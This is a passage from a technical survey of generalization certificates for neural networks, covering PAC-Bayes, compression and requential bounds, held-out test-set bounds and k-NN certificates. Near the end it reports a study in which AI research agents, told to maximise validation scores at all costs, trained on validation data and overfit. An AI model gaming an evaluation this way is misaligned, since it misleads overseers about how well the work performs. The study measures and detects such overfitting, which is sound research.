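| Hidden layers | Parameters | KL divergence (nats) | Test error, SGD network | Test error, noisy network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
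| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls this result a milestone. In the first row, the divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, or 0.016 bits per parameter. Restricting the prior to a region of probability 10^(−2,234) would give the same divergence. Much of the bound's tightness comes from the kl form, since the simpler version of the theorem would give about 24.5% instead of 16.1%.

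The bound is still almost five times the noisy network's test error, and it grows with the network's size while the test error does not. For random labels, part of the excess comes from imperfect optimisation. The prior has an error of about 50% and a divergence of zero, so a perfect optimiser could have reached a bound close to 50%. Dziugaite and Roy note that the noisy network's training error should ideally have risen to nearly 50%, but it rose only to 11%.

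### Priors that have seen part of the data

The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on others. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a network on half of the MNIST images, centred the prior on its weights and computed the bound on the other half. They also minimised a version of the bound that is tighter for small error rates. The table shows the results for all ten digits.

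| Network | Prior centred on | Test error at the centre | Test error, noisy network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | random parameters | 87.9% | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| Fully connected | network trained on half the data | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Convolutional | random parameters | 94.8% | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Convolutional | network trained on half the data | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The learned priors bring the bounds close to the test errors. For the fully connected network, the KL divergence drops from about 8,300 nats to about 30. But the error at the centre of the prior is already as low as the final error, so the second half of the data added almost nothing to learning and was mainly used to check the network.

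Lotfi and colleagues (2022) used compression instead. They trained networks along a small set of directions in parameter space, so that a short list of coefficients describes the whole network. Their error bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10, which Wilson cites, is about the same as the best bound from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 16.7% for a 15-layer network with a prior trained on 70% of the data. Lotfi and colleagues also obtained informative bounds with priors that did not depend on the data.

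*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) derives tighter explicit versions of the kl bound for different ranges of empirical risk, and a way to optimise the 0–1 loss directly. It describes its CIFAR-10 bounds as the first informative ones for neural networks, although the two results above came years earlier. Even so, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) describes the best bounds of this type as significantly weaker than estimates from a separate test set.

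### Language models and dependent tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token. This causes problems for the bounds because the tokens in a text depend on one another and the loss has no upper limit.

Counting whole documents as examples avoids the dependence. But *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Informative bounds then require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance.

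The alternative is to bound a different risk, the expected next-token loss averaged over all n positions. The expectation at each position is over a fresh draw of the next token from the true distribution, with the text before it kept as it is in the training data. For a fixed model, the difference between the expected and actual loss at a position has mean zero given everything before it. Sums of such differences concentrate much like sums of independent ones, so the union bound over codes works as before.

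To limit the loss, Finzi and colleagues mix the model's prediction with a small share α of uniform guessing over the V possible tokens. No token then has a probability below α/V. Let c be the length of the model's description in nats, divided by the number of training tokens, including a negligible term for δ. After an optimal choice of α, their bound is

risk ≤ R̂ + c·ln V + s·√c + √(2c) + rounding loss.

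Here R̂ is the original model's training loss, s measures how much the losses vary, and the last term is the increase in training loss from storing the parameters with fewer bits. The guarantee applies to the rounded and mixed model.

Finzi and colleagues consider a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. With 3 bits per parameter and 50,000 possible tokens, c is about 1/9. The four terms after R̂ are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, which sum to about 1.8. A model with a training loss of 2 nats therefore has a risk of at most 3.8, while uniform guessing has a loss of 11. The leading term in an earlier bound by Lotfi and colleagues was of order √c·ln V rather than c·ln V. In this case it would be about 2.6 instead of 1.2. The newer bound improves on this by using a concentration inequality that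 accounts for how little the losses vary.

They evaluated the bound for the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with each parameter rounded to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because rounding damaged it too much. The bound improved with model size because the training loss, the rounding loss and the variation all fell. But the sum of the two largest terms after R̂, c·ln V and √(2c), stayed at about 2 nats because the description length grew in proportion to the number of tokens.

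If larger models store less information per parameter, a better code could reduce these terms too. Finzi and colleagues estimated this information from the training curve. They took the loss on each token when it first appeared in training, subtracted the loss on that token at the end of training, and added up the differences. The total grew roughly as the square root of the model's size, so c should shrink as models and data grow together. But this estimate is not the length of an actual code, so it does not give a valid bound.

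### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a code with the right behaviour. It transmits only how a network's training data should differ from what the network would already generate. Sending the original data and the training procedure would also let the receiver reproduce the network without a list of its parameters, but a text contains far more detail than a model learns from it. The code uses two models: a student, which the code describes, and a teacher, which trains on real data and stays with the sender.

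1. The sender and the receiver start with the same student, the same training procedure and the same random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. Because of the shared seed, both sides can produce the same list.
3. The sender picks one candidate, using a rule that makes the chosen batch follow the teacher's distribution.
4. The sender transmits the number of that candidate. Both sides train the student on it and return to step 2.

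Sending the number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits. Suppose the student gives heads a probability of 1/2 and the teacher gives it 3/4. Encoding one actual toss with the student's probabilities takes 1 bit, but encoding some toss from the teacher's distribution takes only 0.19 bits per toss when many tosses are encoded together. If the two models agree, a batch takes almost no bits to send, however unpredictable its text is.

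The number of attempts needed to find a suitable candidate grows exponentially with the divergence, so nobody could send a large model this way. However, the bound requires only the length of the code. Qiu and colleagues measure this length by drawing the student's training data directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They show that for a model with 100 million parameters, the actual length would exceed this total by less than 1%, with 99% probability.

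Two adjustments shorten the code. The teacher's parameters are a moving average over recent steps, which removes noise that the student would otherwise have to follow. The sender also occasionally resets the teacher's parameters to the student's and retrains the teacher on real data until it recovers its earlier loss. The new teacher is usually closer to the student, and retraining it adds no bits to the code.

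Qiu and colleagues trained models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, to predict one character at a time out of 96 possibilities. With the number of characters fixed at 2 billion, the bound falls from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grow from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Uniform guessing has a loss of 4.56. For the largest model, storing each parameter in 4 bits would make c·ln V + √(2c) alone about 2.4 nats, more than the entire requential bound.

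### Why the bound improves with size

Larger models reach a lower training loss on the same data, which lowers the first term of the bound. A longer description could cancel this gain, as it does when every parameter takes 4 bits. The requential code avoids this because its length is roughly the area between the loss curves of student and teacher. Larger models learn more from each token, so a large student's loss approaches its teacher's after fewer tokens. In the experiments, the number of bits needed to reach a given loss fell as the parameter count grew a hundredfold. Ensembling models had the same effect.

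Part of this advantage comes from computation, since a larger model's code also takes more computation to decode. Qiu and colleagues think using more computation on small models might compress them further too.

When the data grow in proportion to the model, the code length per parameter falls as a power of the model's size. If this trend continues, the guaranteed gap will go to zero, but the trend has been observed only in models with at most about a billion parameters. In training with repeated passes over 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, because the code length grew faster than the training loss fell.

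### Whether the bounds explain generalization

All of these certificates apply to a modified copy of the network people would normally use. The copy has added noise or fewer bits, or is a student network that imitates the original, and it can behave differently. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the noisy networks made about twice as many test errors as the originals. Zhang and Louis found a larger difference in training error between compressed networks and their originals.

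One can try to transfer a PAC-Bayes bound to the original network by also bounding how much the noise changes the network's outputs. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter prove that this fails for their linear classifier. If the classifier's true generalization gap is at most 0.01, a bound obtained this way is still at least 0.965.

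Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on the distribution of empirical risk among predictors drawn from the prior, so the architecture and the data affect the guarantee only through this distribution. The same network can therefore have a good bound for correct labels and a vacuous one for random labels only if its prior gives more weight to predictors that fit the correct labels than to predictors that fit the random ones.

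They calculate that guaranteeing an error of 1.5% with 60,000 examples requires a prior probability of at least 5 × 10⁻¹² for predictors with a training error below about 1.65%. A prior that sorts the images perfectly into 20 groups but labels the groups at random gives these predictors a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰. However, this threshold comes from a looser bound than the kl theorem, under which the prior needs to favour good predictors much less strongly. If the good predictors make no training errors, a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ is enough, so the prior with 20 groups would easily pass. A prior that labels every image at random would still fail, because it gives the good predictors a probability below 10^(−50,000).

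The objection is stronger for priors trained on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared 14 such PAC-Bayes bounds with the bounds obtained by training only on that part and using the rest as a test set. The test-set bound was better in 13 cases, for example 1.2% instead of 1.6% for the convolutional network on MNIST. (For CIFAR-10 they assumed more held-out images than there were, but correcting this changes their figures by less than 0.1 percentage points.) In these cases PAC-Bayes confirms that the network trained on that part generalizes but does not explain why.

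Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, relate a language model's risk to the number of features active inside it, as measured by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Both networks are fixed before the evaluation, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the model directly. They acknowledge that this simpler bound would be tighter, but defend theirs for the insight it gives into the model's structure. Since a guarantee can be obtained without the features, however, their bound is weak evidence that the features cause the model to generalize.

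Compression with a code chosen without any data comes closer to an explanation, because it identifies a property of the trained network that guarantees a small gap. But the compressibility also needs explaining, as Sterkenburg and colleagues objected. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this for their own argument, which takes the shape of the training curve as given. The requential code also counts everything the student learned during training, including what it later forgot, so the code may be longer than the final network requires.

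## Certificates that use held-out data

PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds usually certify a noisy or compressed copy of a network. Held-out examples can certify the original network, because it was trained without them and Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies. When the error rate is small, a sharper inequality gives a bound much closer to the held-out error.

### The kl form of the test-set bound

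Let R̂ be the average loss of a fixed predictor f on n held-out examples, with losses between 0 and 1. *A Note on the Chernoff Bound for Random Variables* (2022) states the inequality

P(R̂ ≤ R(f) − t) ≤ exp(−n·kl(R(f) − t ‖ R(f))),

where kl is the divergence between two error rates from the PAC-Bayes theorem. Write U(q, c) for the largest p such that kl(q‖p) ≤ c. With probability at least 1 − δ,

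R(f) ≤ U(R̂, ln(1/δ)/n).

For the 0–1 loss, the number of test errors has a binomial distribution, so the bound can be computed exactly. It is the largest true error rate at which the probability of getting the observed number of errors or fewer is at least δ. The table gives these upper limits for 10,000 test examples at 95% confidence.

| Measured error rate | Hoeffding | kl form | Binomial form |
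|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.22% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 2.22% | 1.26% | 1.18% |
| 8% | 9.22% | 8.68% | 8.46% |

Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much random variation as an error rate of 50% would produce, but an accurate classifier's errors vary far less. If the classifier makes no errors on the reserved examples, the kl margin is about ln(1/δ)/n, so it shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. The kl form also covers regression. If the running example has an average squared loss of 0.02 on 10,000 reserved examples, its risk is at most 0.024, compared with 0.032 from Hoeffding's inequality. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should use the test-set bound when reporting classification results.

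The description-length bound also has a kl form, with (C(f)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n on the right-hand side. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes it as the tightest bound that uses the same data for training and evaluation. With 60,000 examples, reserving 10,000 for evaluation gives a right-hand side of 0.0003. If all 60,000 are used for both training and evaluation, the network's description can have at most 21 bits to match that value, which is too few to encode the prompt "Is this hate speech?"

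The network cannot learn from the reserved examples, which matters most when data are scarce. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compared PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out bounds on synthetic problems with about 30 to 60 examples. PAC-Bayes was competitive with the kl form of the held-out bound, but the binomial form was tighter even with so few examples.

### Nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer

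In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) certify a network trained on all the labelled data. They represent each input by the vector that the last hidden layer passes to the final linear layer. A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier finds the k labelled examples whose vectors are closest to a new input's vector and predicts their most common label.

They split the training set into five parts, or folds. For each fold they train a second network, the fold network, on the other four folds with the same settings. The k-NN classifier uses the fold network's vectors for those four folds. The certificate depends on three measured shares:

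- e₁ is the share of examples in the fold that the k-NN classifier gets wrong.
- e₂ is the share of the same examples on which the k-NN classifier and the fold network disagree.
- e₃ is the share of m extra inputs on which the fold network and the full network disagree.

Whenever the full network is wrong, the k-NN classifier is wrong, or it disagrees with the fold network, or the two networks disagree. Otherwise all three predictions would equal the correct label. The full network's risk is therefore at most the sum of the three probabilities, and the kl inequality limits each of them. With probability at least 1 − δ − δ′,

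R ≤ U(e₁, c) + U(e₂, c) + U(e₃, c′),

c = [ln(70/δ) + ln(s + 1)]/s and c′ = [ln(5/δ′) + ln(m + 1)]/m,

where s is the number of examples in the fold. The factor 70 comes from a union bound over two shares, five folds and seven values of k, so one may report the best combination. The terms ln(s + 1) and ln(m + 1) come from a looser tail inequality than the one above. Without ln(s + 1), c would be less than half as large for a fold of 10,000 examples and δ = 0.025.

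The extra inputs need no labels, because e₃ compares only predictions. They cannot come from the fold, since the full network has trained on it and has probably fitted its labels. The certificate measures e₃ instead of relying on a theoretical stability bound, so it works for any optimiser.

### Networks trained from scratch

Göring and colleagues used the standard test images as the extra inputs and ignored their labels. The last column below shows the kl test-set bound computed with those labels, at the same 95% confidence.

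| Network and dataset | Test error | Certificate | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.8% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 31.9% | 13.1% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 44.6% | 95.5% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% | 38.3% |

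The 44.6% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is the first informative certificate they know of for an unmodified network on that dataset.

### Frozen pretrained features

The certificate is simpler if the representation comes from a network trained on other data. Göring and colleagues build the k-NN classifier from 80% of the labelled target data and test it on the remaining 20%. The resulting certificate is a test-set bound with a small allowance for choosing k. It applies to the k-NN classifier, not to the pretrained network's own output layer.

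With frozen features from a 304-million-parameter version of DINOv2, a self-supervised image model, the certificates are as follows.

| Dataset | k-NN error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 20.9% | 23.1% |

A version with 1.1 billion parameters gave almost the same result on ImageNet, 23.5%. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had a certificate of 20.1% with pretrained weights and 65.8% with random ones.

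### What the three terms add

For the networks trained from scratch, using the labels of the test images would give a much tighter bound. Even without those labels, the bound would always be tighter without the k-NN classifier. One could instead test the fold network directly on its fold, where its error rate is at most e₁ + e₂, and then add its disagreement with the full network.

Göring and colleagues defend the longer route as a diagnosis of where generalization fails. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the three terms are 43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%, so its features separate the classes poorly and its predictions also change a lot when a fold is missing. (For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 they list 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. These sum to 8.7% instead of 12.4%, so they cannot all be the terms of the theorem.)

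They also applied the diagnosis to double descent, using ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 20% random labels. As the width grew, the k-NN error fell steadily. The disagreement between the k-NN classifier and the network rose to a peak near the width at which the network could just fit the training data, then fell sharply. This indicates that the temporary rise in test error comes from the final linear layer. In another test, they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every weight of a ResNet-18. The network's accuracy fell to 67%, while k-NN on its features still reached 84%. They suggest that PAC-Bayes bounds are often loose because the final layer is so sensitive to noise.

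This is useful information, but one can measure the three shares without any theorem. The certificate only adds margins for sampling error.

### Destroying class geometry

Göring and colleagues tested whether well-separated classes cause good generalization by training six-layer networks on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with an extra penalty. At every hidden layer, the penalty is the average squared cosine similarity between the vectors of training examples from the same class. Minimising it pushes these vectors towards right angles to one another, so examples of the same class no longer lie close together. The penalty does not directly constrain the network's output.

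Training ran for 5,000 epochs, with the penalty starting after the first 5 and rising to full strength over the next 500. Training accuracy stayed near 100% for all four activation functions, while test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. The k-NN classifier's accuracy also fell sharply.

The experiment shows that a network can fit the same training labels with or without useful features. It is weaker evidence that class geometry is the cause, because a strong penalty on every hidden layer may change much else about the network. The k-NN error is also the held-out error of a classifier built on the same features, so one would expect it to rise with the test error. The experiment included only one run per activation function, and the timing of the two declines differed between functions.

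### Other certificates for unmodified networks

*Bound to Disagree* uses a surrogate network instead of a k-NN classifier. The risk of the target network is at most the surrogate's risk plus the probability that the two disagree, which can be bounded using unlabelled inputs. For a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, the certificate at 99% confidence was 35.1% with a compressed surrogate, 28.1% with a PAC-Bayes surrogate and 17.4% with a network trained on a random subset of the data. The last surrogate gave the tightest certificate because the rest of the labelled data could be used to test it.

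The disagreement set was about 9,000 images from the original training set, with their labels ignored. If the labels were used, the kl test-set bound would be about 6.6%. The method is more useful for comparing two versions of a network, which requires no labels. For 4-bit versions of two language models that classified Amazon reviews, it bounded the change in error rate at about 2 percentage points.

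Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use a different method that needs no held-out labels. They divide the input space into 200 regions and add a term to the training error that depends on how many training examples fall into each. For 30 ImageNet networks, the certificates ranged from 40% to 56% with random regions and from 30% to 46% with regions based on ImageNet's validation images.

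With the first set of random regions, the added term is 36.65 points for every network, because it depends only on the images. The Inception network that fitted random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8%, so the formula would limit its risk to about 41%. But its true error rate on random labels from 1,000 classes is 99.9%, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated. Its proof fixes the trained network and still treats the training examples as independent draws, although the network depends on them. The certificates are above the measured test errors of all 30 networks, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

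### Reusing a validation set

A similar dependence arises when researchers reuse a validation set. If the candidate models are fixed in advance, a union bound accounts for choosing the best one. In ordinary research, however, each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones.

Suppose the labels are coin flips, so no classifier can do better than 50% on new data. Someone scores 1,000 random classifiers on 10,000 validation examples, reverses the predictions of every classifier that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote gets about 60% of the validation examples right, 10 points more than it can get on new data. The margin of error for 1,001 predictors fixed in advance is only 2.3 points, but it doesn't apply here because the vote depends on 1,000 yes/no answers from the validation set. Those answers determine which of 2^1,000 possible votes is used, and a union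 bound over all of them gives a margin of 18.7 points, which covers the 10-point gap.

### Research agents limited to short messages

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply this counting argument to AI agents that do machine-learning research. An explorer agent improves a model using validation scores. A second agent summarises the strategy in a prompt of at most B tokens, and a third, the reproducer, trains a new model from this prompt and the training data alone. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are at most V^(B+1) possible prompts, so with probability at least 1 − δ the reproducer's validation loss is within

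√([(B+1)·ln V + ln(2/δ)]/(2n))

of its risk. This is the description-length argument with the prompt as the description. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, the margin is about 20 points at 95% confidence. Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely.

They tested the agents on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. At 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had improved its model, a reproducer with a 32-token prompt came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it. This standard is lenient, since it allows an accuracy of 94% to drop to 89.3%. Reproducers with an empty prompt only matched the explorer's first attempts, so the prompts carried useful information. One language-modelling strategy could be compressed to 16 tokens but not to 8.

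The prompt bound covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. To certify the explorer directly, Bertran and colleagues replaced its validation scores with a single bit that showed whether each model beat the best so far. They fixed a budget of 50 queries and 7 improvements in advance. The seventh improvement can then occur in about 14 million patterns of answers, which gives a margin of 4.7 points for 5,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, where the final accuracy was about 94%, the kl form reduced this to 2.5 points below the measured accuracy and 2.0 above it. On all eight tasks, the explorer matched or slightly exceeded its full-score performance when given one-bit feedback.

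The agents could still overfit when the set-up encouraged it. Bertran and colleagues gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate held-out data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. Most of these explorers trained directly on the validation data, so the test may not detect subtler overfitting as well. The guarantees also fail if a language model saw the validation data during its own training, because that information does not pass through the prompt or the one-bit answers.

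### Data from another distribution

Even when models have not overfit to a test set, their accuracy on it can be a poor estimate of their accuracy on new data. Bertran and colleagues describe a 2019 study that built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy was clearly lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over, which suggests that overfitting to the old sets was not the main cause of the drop. Held-out certificates apply only to the distribution the held-out examples came from, and even a careful attempt to repeat the original sampling can produce a different distribution.

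Göring and colleagues built a new k-NN classifier from labelled images in ImageNet-V2, the new ImageNet test set, and tested it on other images from the same set. With DINOv2 features, the certificate is 43.0%. They present these results as an extension to distribution shift, but no guarantee carries over from ImageNet, because both steps used ImageNet-V2. The margin is wider, about 5.5 points instead of 2.2, mainly because there were fewer evaluation images, about 2,000, although they attribute it to the harder setting.

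Unlabelled inputs from a new distribution can show that two networks agree there, but they cannot bound the error rate, because both networks may be making the same mistakes. Labelled examples from the new distribution allow a new test-set bound. If a network makes no errors on 300 of them, the bound limits its error rate there to 1% at 95% confidence. This bound also holds only while new inputs keep coming from the same distribution.
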